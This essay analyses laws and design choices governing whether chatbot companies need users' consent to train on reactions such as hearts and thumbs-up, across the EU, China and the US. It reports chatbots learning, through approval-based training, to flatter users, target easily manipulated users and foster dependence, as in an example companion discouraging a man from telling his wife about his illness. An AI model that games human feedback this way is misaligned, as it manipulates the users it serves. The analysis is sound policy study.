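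The bill's definition of consent is close to the GDPR's. The request would have to appear in a standalone disclosure in plain language, and refusing could take no more steps than agreeing. Accepting general terms, continuing to use the chatbot or doing nothing would not count as consent. A provider could not charge people more, give them worse service or turn them away because they refused. It also could not rely on a legitimate interest instead of consent, as it can under the GDPR.

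However, the bill's wording fits some training signals badly. It defines training as using "input data" to adjust a model, and input data as information, such as text or photos, that a user provides to the chatbot. A thumbs-up is plausibly information the user provides. Coming back the next day or leaving a reply unmarked is much less clearly so, though a company could turn either into a label. A company could argue that it may train on such signals without asking, as long as it doesn't use what the user typed. The bill also exempts training to fix identified risks of harm to users, which makes sense because a company shouldn't need a user's permission to stop its chatbot from encouraging suicide.

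People could sue for their actual losses or for up to $10,000 per violation, whichever was greater. A company that trained on the chats of 1,000 adults without asking could owe up to $10 million if a court counted each person as one violation. Few other American bills go this far. Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *Common Chatbot Provisions*, found in February that many state and federal proposals dealt with the storage or sale of chat data. A smaller group would restrict training, but only on minors' data.

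Existing federal law mainly protects people from broken promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices. In February 2024 its staff warned AI companies that it may be unfair or deceptive to start using people's data for training and to tell them only through a quiet, retroactive change to the terms of service or privacy policy. The agency took a similar position in 2004, when it brought a case against Gateway Learning, the company behind Hooked on Phonics, for renting out customers' information after promising not to and then changing its privacy policy to allow it.

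This protects a user who relied on what a company told her, but not one who was never told anything useful. A company has broken no promise if it reserved the right to train on chats from its first day, or if it changes its rules openly and only for the future. When Anthropic moved from opt-in to opt-out training in 2025, it announced the change and applied it to new and resumed chats, so it was not the quiet, retroactive change that the FTC's staff described. The FTC's position limits how a company may change its terms, but barely addresses whether training should have required separate consent.

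### Limits on what the training may aim at

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to decide something they otherwise would not have, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

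In its guidelines on the ban, also from February 2025, the European Commission recognizes that a system may learn manipulative techniques because training on human feedback can be gamed. This happened to the models that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users. A company can't defend such a system by arguing that users agreed to the training. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

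But the threshold is high. A regulator would have to show an impaired decision and significant harm, as well as how the system was designed, so Geopolitechs seems too quick to suggest that a companion designed to hook its users would clearly break the law. A chatbot that flatters a woman into sending a flawed cover letter would probably fall outside the ban, even if she didn't get the job as a result. The ban also applies to AI systems and what they do to people, so it gives users no say over whether their reactions are used to build one.

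China's final measures come closer to regulating the optimization target. Under Article 10, providers may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology, or induce addiction and dependence, and there is no exception for users who agree. This is an odd contrast with Article 16, which lets a company train on ordinary chats without asking anyone, provided that the service has none of these goals.

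A service's aim is hard to establish. A company that trains an AI companion to make users more likely to return the next day can say that its goal is user satisfaction and that return visits merely measure it. A regulator who looked only at stated goals would then find nothing wrong, even if the training produced dependence. Article 8 partly closes this gap by also banning certain conduct. Providers may not cater to users so excessively that they induce dependence and damage users' real relationships, or manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests.

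Officials will have some chance to check a provider's stated goals. A provider has to submit a safety assessment when it launches a service and again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers how the provider handles training data, but the measures don't expressly require it to disclose what the training rewards. Where no other law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a violation faces a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), a maximum that doubles if someone's life or health suffers. The authorities can also order the service to shut down, which would be a much greater deterrent.

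California legislators have tried to describe the unwanted training result directly. *Companion chatbots* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, analyses the bill AB 2023 as it stood in April. The bill defines "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". A reply is excessively sycophantic if it is likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy or choices. Operators of companion chatbots would have to take measures to prevent such replies to children.

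Because the definition includes effects, a company could not avoid it by saying that nobody meant to build a chatbot that flatters. The definition is still hard to apply to a single reply, because "Your letter is lovely" might be an honest opinion or the product of training on heart reactions. An investigator would need to compare many replies or see the reward that the company used. The duty also protects only children, so a company could still train its chatbot to flatter adults.

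### A thumbs-up after a message about illness

Suppose a man tells an AI companion that he has multiple sclerosis and hasn't told his wife. The companion replies that he doesn't have to tell anyone yet, because he can always talk to it. He gives the reply a thumbs-up, and the company wants to train on the conversation and the rating. The same evening he complains about a quarrel with his brother, without mentioning his illness, and gives that reply a thumbs-up too.

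| Rule | Illness | Quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR today | Explicit consent, unless another exception applies | No consent if legitimate interest suffices |
| GDPR with the Council's changes | No consent if the health data are incidental | No consent if legitimate interest suffices |
| China's 2025 draft | Separate consent | Separate consent |
| China's final measures | Separate consent | No separate consent |
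| Washington's health data law | Consent | No consent |
| US federal bill | Affirmative consent | Affirmative consent |

Under the current GDPR, the company cannot rely on legitimate interest alone for the first conversation. The Council's changes might let it keep the conversation by arguing that it logs every rating and never set out to collect health data. That argument would be reasonable for a coding assistant but weak for a companion that invites people to talk about their troubles, since the company should expect some of them to mention an illness.

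In China, the answer depends on the service as well as the illness. If the man had asked a medical information service a factual question about multiple sclerosis, the measures on companions would not apply, but the general law on personal information still would. In the United States, the FTC could act if the company had promised not to train on his chats and then did. Otherwise, his protection depends largely on where he lives.

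The rules that would give him a choice all let the company ask about training in general. None clearly requires it to explain that his thumbs-up may teach the companion to keep other people from confiding in their families. In China, he would have a better complaint about the reply itself. A companion that regularly offered itself as a substitute for a user's wife could breach Article 8, and also Article 10 if that was the service's goal. In the EU, he would have to show that the reply was manipulative and likely to cause significant harm, perhaps by leading him to put off treatment. California's bill would not help him because he is an adult. If he were 15, it would require the operator to take measures to keep the companion from discouraging him from telling an adult about a health concern.

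## What a separate consent would have to contain, and where it fails

A company that wanted users' separate consent to train on their reactions would have to tell them what they were agreeing to, let them refuse, and let them change their minds later. It would also have to make sure the chatbot had not itself produced the agreement, and find another way to protect people who never agreed. Current products meet some of these requirements, but no request for consent can meet them all.

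### Telling users what they agree to

A user needs to know which of her reactions the company will use, and this can be hard to find out. Key Discussions' *Don’t even “Dismiss” the “How is Claude doing this session?” prompt* describes a blogger who had opted out of training and avoided the thumbs buttons, because pressing one could release the whole conversation. Then Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, began asking how the session was going. The blogger chose "Dismiss", saw a brief thank-you for the feedback, and concluded that dismissing the question might have handed over the session for training. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, it had not, because the company records only a rating when someone answers or dismisses the question, and it cannot use that rating for training. The blogger also wondered whether OpenAI would count a message that began "Good job" as feedback. OpenAI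 gives the thumbs buttons as an example of feedback but does not provide a full list.

She also needs to know what the company trains the chatbot to do more of. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared five chatbot services and found that companies use "improve" for several activities. They may train new models on conversations, adjust models through reinforcement learning, build abuse filters, or analyse how people use the product. Someone could welcome the abuse filters but object to the reinforcement learning. Even a user who understood all four activities would not know whether the company rewards the chatbot for correct answers or for hearts.

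Users can at least tell from the name of OpenAI's setting, "Improve the model for everyone", that the result will reach other people, but the name presupposes that those people will benefit. As Christakis recounts, *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) says the wording works by making people feel guilty about refusing.

All of this can fit in a short document. TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* quotes a notice in which Google told Gemini users, in 35 words, that people review some saved chats, how to stop this, and what not to type in the meantime. A company could as easily tell users that it trains its chatbot to earn more hearts.

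A consent notice could not tell users how the chatbot will pursue its training target. Nobody at Meta could have warned users that training on heart reactions would lead the chatbot to say goodbye to people who weren't leaving. Consent can still be valid, because people can permit things whose results they can't foresee. A company can disclose the target, the faults that similar training has produced, and the possibility of others.

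Such a warning may still do little good when it matters. Lange (2026) points out in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that a company can warn people at sign-up that its chatbot tends to agree with them, but that they will forget the warning or assume the current conversation is an exception.

### Authorized deception

Psychologists have a related problem, because some studies work only if the volunteers are deceived. A researcher who wants to measure the placebo effect may tell people that an inert cream relieves pain. In 2004 the bioethicists David Wendler and Franklin Miller proposed that researchers ask volunteers to authorize such deception in advance. The consent form states that the researchers have deliberately misdescribed part of the study, that an independent ethics committee has checked that the form describes the major risks accurately, and that volunteers will learn the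 truth at the end. Volunteers who sign agree to be deceived without knowing which part of the description is false.

The StarCraft players who opted in to meeting AlphaStar similarly agreed not to be told which opponent it was. A chatbot company could ask users to accept that the chatbot may learn to influence them in ways the company can't describe beforehand. The company could have outsiders test each version and publish their findings, which would replace the explanation participants get at the end of a study.

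However, the committee can judge whether the psychologist's deception is dangerous because she knows what she is hiding, whereas the chatbot company doesn't know what its system will learn, so no committee could vouch for it before training. Outsiders can test the finished version, but the vetoes in the experiments by Williams and colleagues show how easily a judge can miss subtle steering.

Another difference is that the psychologist needs deception to run her study, whereas a company can give good advice about cover letters without it. If the company finds that its chatbot has learned to lie, it should correct the fault, whatever users have authorized. Wendler and Miller's proposal is therefore a good model for admitting ignorance in a consent form, but a company could not reasonably use it as permission to leave a known deception in place.

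### Being able to refuse

Most chatbot companies assume that users agree to training. King and colleagues examined the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. At most of these companies, users who objected had to opt out, and the others offered no way to opt out. In February 2026, Christakis found that training was on by default at four of five services, and could not tell from the fifth's public documents how its setting worked.

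OpenAI trains by default on chats from personal accounts, but not on those from business, enterprise or education workspaces, according to its *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Opt-in training is therefore possible, and customers who can bargain for it already get it. In the EU and the UK, Google relies on consent when it uses people's audio to improve its services, but on legitimate interest when it uses their chats, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (October 2026).

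A company can avoid setting a default by requiring each new user to choose yes or no to training before she starts. Some people will click without reading, but the company will at least have an explicit answer from everyone, including those who would never have opened the settings.

A user who refuses training should also keep every feature the company could provide without it. In ChatGPT, people who turn training off keep their chat history. In Gemini, one setting controls both whether Google saves chats and whether it uses them to improve its AI, so a user who refuses that use also loses her saved conversations. If she leaves the setting on, Google can't tell whether she agrees to training or only wants her chats saved.

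Users who have turned off training can still supply training data by pressing a feedback button. If they press thumbs-up or thumbs-down in ChatGPT, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. In Gemini, Google collects the feedback along with context that includes the last 24 hours of the user's chats and any files in them. Google can use this material to develop its AI and keeps it for up to three years. Suppose a woman who has switched off saving talks to Gemini about her marriage in the morning and her cover letter in the afternoon. If she presses thumbs-down because Gemini missed a misspelled name in the letter, she may also give Google what she said about her husband.

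Companies learn little from a thumbs-down if they can't see what went wrong, so they have a reason to collect context. But they could ask for permission. After a user rates a session in Claude Code, Anthropic may then ask to look at the transcript, and it uploads nothing unless she chooses yes. Anthropic has ruled out training on these transcripts, but the same two steps would work for consent to training. OpenAI has shown a note on a feedback form explaining that it may train on the current chat. That helps if the user sees the note before she sends anything and can still back out.

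Christakis recommends that companies make refusals "feedback-proof", so that one click can't override an earlier choice. This seems right, since a single click is weak evidence that someone has changed her mind.

### Changing one's mind

Withdrawing from training doesn't undo past training, just as leaving a drug trial doesn't undo the doses a volunteer has already taken. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that when a user turns training off, the company stops using her new chats and leaves her stored ones out of future training runs. Her data stay in the runs it has already started and the models it has already trained.

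Deleting the label from a single heart leaves the reward model and the chatbot unchanged. To remove the heart completely, a company would also have to retrain the reward model without that label, then retrain the chatbot, which learned from the old scores.

Pistilli and Trevelin describe a method called SISA that reduces the computing needed for removal. The developer divides the data into separate portions, trains a model on each, and combines the models' predictions. With a million labels in 20 portions, removing one heart means retraining on about 50,000 labels instead of a million. That might work for a reward model, but the company would still have to retrain the chatbot. The French data protection authority has recommended that developers who still have their training data retrain periodically to honour removal requests, unless the burden is disproportionate. Pistilli and Trevelin doubt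 that so much computing is a proportionate response.

King and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission made three companies delete both the personal information they had used to train AI systems and the resulting algorithms. Deleting an algorithm removes the influence of everyone's data at once, so regulators can use it to punish a company that trained unlawfully, but it doesn't work for a single user who has changed her mind.

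Protecting users' privacy can make withdrawal even harder. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID before using it, and Google disconnects reviewed feedback from her account. Both steps protect her if someone reads the conversation, but a company that no longer knows which heart was hers may be unable to remove it.

Pistilli and Trevelin go too far in concluding that people cannot meaningfully withdraw consent from AI training. People validly consent to many things they can't reverse, such as getting a tattoo or donating a kidney, as long as they know this beforehand. Under the GDPR, too, withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful. The woman with the cover letter would lose very little if the effect of one old heart reaction stayed in the weights. She has more reason to care whether the company stops using her reactions from now on, which it can do.

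### Whether the chatbot has shaped the answer

A person's agreement is weaker evidence of what she would choose for herself if another party has shaped her wishes. Pistilli and Trevelin describe a related problem they call the autonomy trap. A person exercises her autonomy when she consents to training, but she may help build a system that later restricts it. For example, people let a lender train a system on their financial histories, and the system then classifies some of them as risky and limits their access to credit or housing.

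Their examples concern systems that profile people, predict their behaviour or imitate them. Training on approval could create a different trap by changing what a person wants instead of what she can get. Suppose the woman agrees to training in January and the company asks her to renew a year later, after she has spent that year with a chatbot that has learned to please people like her. Cheng and colleagues found that people who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Lange adds that long use of an assistant optimized for engagement can shift a person's preferences towards ones it can satisfy more easily. If the woman agrees again, she may do so partly because of the training the company is asking about.

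But friends, teachers and advertisers also shape what people want, and nobody thinks this invalidates every later choice. A man can sincerely renew his wedding vows even though ten years of marriage have changed him. Influence undermines consent when it bypasses a person's judgment. The woman's renewed consent is therefore sound if she trusts the chatbot because it was right about her letters, but not if she trusts it because it flattered her. Neither she nor the company can easily tell which happened.

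The company can at least keep the chatbot out of the decision by making the request in fixed text outside the chat. In February 2026, Christakis put a similar question to five chatbots, asking how likely it was that unpublished academic ideas from a chat would reach other users. Each answer began by describing the risk as very low, extremely low or negligible, which would have reassured anyone who stopped reading there. Each then acknowledged that training could pass ideas on and recommended precautions. DeepSeek's chatbot also advised against sharing any idea that the user wouldn't want to see on a public blog.

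It also matters when a company asks for this consent. Before the first chat, the chatbot has had no influence on the user, but she knows little about it. After six months she knows much more, but the chatbot has had time to influence her. The company could ask at both points and train on her reactions only while both answers are yes.

### People who never agreed

The woman can agree to let her own reactions train the chatbot, but the new version will also talk to people who refused, people who joined later and people who are easy to manipulate.

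Blood donation is similar. Donors consent to giving blood, but however carefully the blood service informs them, it still has to test the blood for infections to protect the patients who receive it. Similarly, users' consent can make it permissible to train a chatbot on their reactions, but the chatbot could still be unsafe for other people.

Asking for consent could increase the danger to other people. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to target gameable users even when they made up only 2% of users. Suppose a service has a million users, 20,000 of them gameable. Gameable users may trust the chatbot more, so suppose 60% of them agree to training, compared with 20% of everyone else. The company would train on 12,000 gameable users and 196,000 others, raising the gameable share from 2% to almost 6%. These rates are invented, and if gameable users mostly refused, the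 model would have less opportunity to learn how to exploit them. But a company can't assume that the people who agree are typical.

It might try to identify vulnerable people in advance, for example by age or diagnosis, and give them a different chatbot. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, argue that no list of vulnerable groups can be complete, because vulnerability depends on circumstances. Someone who isn't vulnerable in January may be in March, after a diagnosis, a divorce or the loss of a job. The paper would still give children extra protection from the start, but otherwise adjust the system's replies to what is happening in the conversation. The same argument applies to consent, because someone who agrees to training in January may be one of the gameable users by March.

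A company can also tell everyone who uses the chatbot that it was trained on other people's approval, so that they can treat its praise with caution. The most gullible users would probably benefit least from this warning. Some of the people affected never use the chatbot, such as a husband whose wife has read in its reply that their quarrel was entirely his fault.

### A model notice

A company that tried to meet these requirements might write something like this:

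> **May we train this chatbot on your reactions?**
>
> If you say yes, we will record your hearts, your thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and whether you keep chatting after a reply. We will use them to train the chatbot to write replies that get more hearts and longer chats. The new version will talk to everyone who uses this service.
>
> The chatbot may learn to flatter or pressure people, or to do things we have not thought of. We test for this and publish the results every three months, but we will miss some of it.
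>
> If you say no, you keep every feature, and pressing a feedback button later will not change your answer. If you say yes, you can change your mind at any time. We will then stop using your reactions, but we cannot remove what the chatbot has already learned.
>
> Yes / No

| Requirement | Met by the notice | Still unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Which reactions count, what training raises, who meets the result | Which strategies the chatbot will learn |
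| Choice | No default, no penalty, no exception for feedback buttons | Whether people read before choosing |
| Withdrawal | An end to future use | Influence on existing models |
| Independence | A fixed text outside the chat | Trust that the chatbot has already won |
| Other people | A warning that they will meet the result | Their safety |

The phrase "more hearts and longer chats" would probably put some people off. The publisher of the tax assistant could write that it trains on repeated questions to make its explanations clearer, and few users would mind. Requiring companies to state the target in plain words would therefore give them a reason to pick targets they are willing to state. That incentive could matter more than the effect on any one user, especially since most people in the bargaining experiments opted in without reading.

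The duty would work only if companies could not evade it through careful wording. A company could test ten versions of the notice on its users and keep whichever got the most agreement. It would then have optimized the request for consent the same way it optimized the chatbot, and the chosen notice might say "better conversations" instead of "longer chats".

### Making the request better

One response to these problems is to improve the buttons and notices themselves. For *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) worked with the online marketplace eBay to study how companies collect feedback. They examined 32 products and drew up 11 heuristics for judging a design, such as whether people can find the feedback tool and whether its wording is clear. Twenty-four eBay experts then rated a selection of products against them. Common faults included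 tools that were hard to find, unclear terms and little attention to what users gain. Frik and colleagues used the findings to design a prototype, which they tested with 13 eBay buyers and sellers.

Clearer terms would have helped the blogger who was afraid to press "Dismiss", but good feedback and valid consent are different goals. The prototype was meant to make giving feedback efficient and pleasant while supplying product teams with rich data. A company could do all this and collect many more reactions from people who still don't know what the company is training the chatbot to do. To support valid consent as well, a designer would have to check whether people who have used the tool can correctly explain what will happen to their feedback.

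The main drawback of asking properly is lost data, and the loss would be uneven. Suppose each user of a chatbot receives ten replies a week, one reply in a thousand gets a heart, and a tenth of users agree to training.

| Weekly users | Hearts a week without asking | Hearts a week with consent | Time to collect 100,000 with consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 5 million | 500,000 | Under two days |
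| 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 | About 19 years |

Meta trained its reward model on about 100,000 heart reactions. On these assumptions, a very large company could ask everyone for consent and still do this kind of training, while a small one would have to give it up or buy data elsewhere. A strict consent rule could therefore strengthen the largest companies.

Better feedback might make up for some of the loss. Frik and colleagues cite an experiment in which models learned best from a combination of human feedback, including ratings, written comments and reasons for a failure. A thousand willing users who explain what went wrong may be more useful than many more who only tap a heart icon.

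### Duties of loyalty

Consent makes users responsible for protecting themselves. In some unequal relationships, the law instead makes the more powerful person a fiduciary, who must use that power for the other's benefit. A trustee who manages a child's inheritance can't put the money into his own struggling business, even if the investment turns out well. Lange argues that many AI developers have similar duties. They control systems that affect users' health, time and decisions. Users can't check how developers exercise that control, and they come to rely on the systems over months of use. A developer that designs an assistant to present itself as acting for the user in effect undertakes to act for the user. Lange holds that the terms of service can't cancel this undertaking.

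This view distinguishes between training signals according to whose interests they serve. Applied to the systems described earlier, it gives roughly these results:

| What the company trains on | Example | Lange's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Signs that the user benefited | Whether a programmer keeps the code | No conflict |
| Satisfaction | Hearts | An imperfect guide, and a breach of loyalty if the company leaves a known fault in place because fixing it would cost engagement |
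| Retention or revenue | Whether she returns the next day | A conflict of interest |

A company must first try to eliminate a conflict of interest. If it can't, it must neutralize the conflict, for example by separating the team responsible for engagement from the team that trains the model, and by letting outsiders review the training. If that fails, it must stop the activity. Lange thinks this conflict is especially difficult to neutralize because a company that trains on engagement builds it into the system, whereas a financial adviser's commission is separate from her advice.

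A duty of loyalty helps where consent is weakest, because it doesn't depend on anyone reading a notice and the developer owes it to gameable users as much as to careful ones. But it covers only people who use a system over an extended period. If the woman asked about her cover letter once and never came back, the company probably wouldn't be her fiduciary. Consent may also still be able to release a company from the duty. Fine print can't do this, but clients can often agree to a lawyer's or trustee's particular conflict after full disclosure. To protect users from agreements they can't properly assess, lawmakers would have to make the duty binding even when users have consented, as China has done by banning certain goals in its Article 10.

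That would be paternalistic. Some adults enjoy a companion that adores them and know quite well why it does. A loyal company would have to decide whether this is in their interest, and it might decide wrongly. Lange limits the danger with a duty of good faith. Under this duty, a developer exceeds its authority if it makes an existing assistant challenge users more purely because it thinks this would be good for them, even if the developer is right. It should document its reasons and, where possible, let users choose. The limit is reasonable, but it brings consent back in, because the company again has to find out what users really want.

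Loyalty would also require the company to monitor its users more. Lange's duty of care includes looking for harm that builds up over months, which a company can detect only by analysing many people's conversations. Lange acknowledges that this gives the company more power over its users. Someone who objected to training because she didn't want the company to study her reactions might find this remedy worse than the training.

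### Not training on approval

A company could also stop training on users' approval and train instead on the judgments of paid experts, on whether code passes its tests, or on whether a tax form was filled in correctly. This would protect other people better than consent does, because the company would no longer reward the chatbot for whatever pleases users who can be manipulated. For this to work, the company would also have to stop using users' approval to choose between finished versions.

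A separate consent would not end flattery. Lange notes that sycophancy arises wherever companies train on human ratings, because paid raters also tend to reward answers that agree with them. But a company can give paid raters instructions, check their work and ask them to verify facts. It can't do any of this with a user who taps a heart before leaving.

The company would lose information, including the kind of complaints that Don-Yehiya and colleagues found useful. Frik and colleagues describe users' feedback as cheap, plentiful and potentially more representative than that of hired annotators, so it would make sense to keep much of it. An engineer can investigate a report that a chatbot gave the wrong tax deadline, and train the model on the correct one, without rewarding the model for being liked. The company would still owe users an honest account of how it used their reports, but users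 would no longer have to fear that they were teaching the chatbot to win them over.

A complete ban would also override people who want to help, like many commenters in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey. And if only some companies or countries gave up training on approval, users might move to chatbots that were more fun to talk to. Xu and colleagues similarly argue that rules against warm or intimate replies drive people to role-play communities and to models that nobody supervises.

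Christakis suggests a narrower restriction. Companies would offer a "Sealed Mode" for subjects such as health and wellbeing, with no training, no advertising and strict limits on who can read the chats. Everyone could still contribute to training through ordinary conversations. But people don't sort their troubles by subject before they start typing. The woman might open an ordinary chat about her cover letter and mention, three messages later, that she has had panic attacks since she lost her last job. The seal would protect her only if the company applied it to the whole conversation from then on, including the heart she taps at the end.
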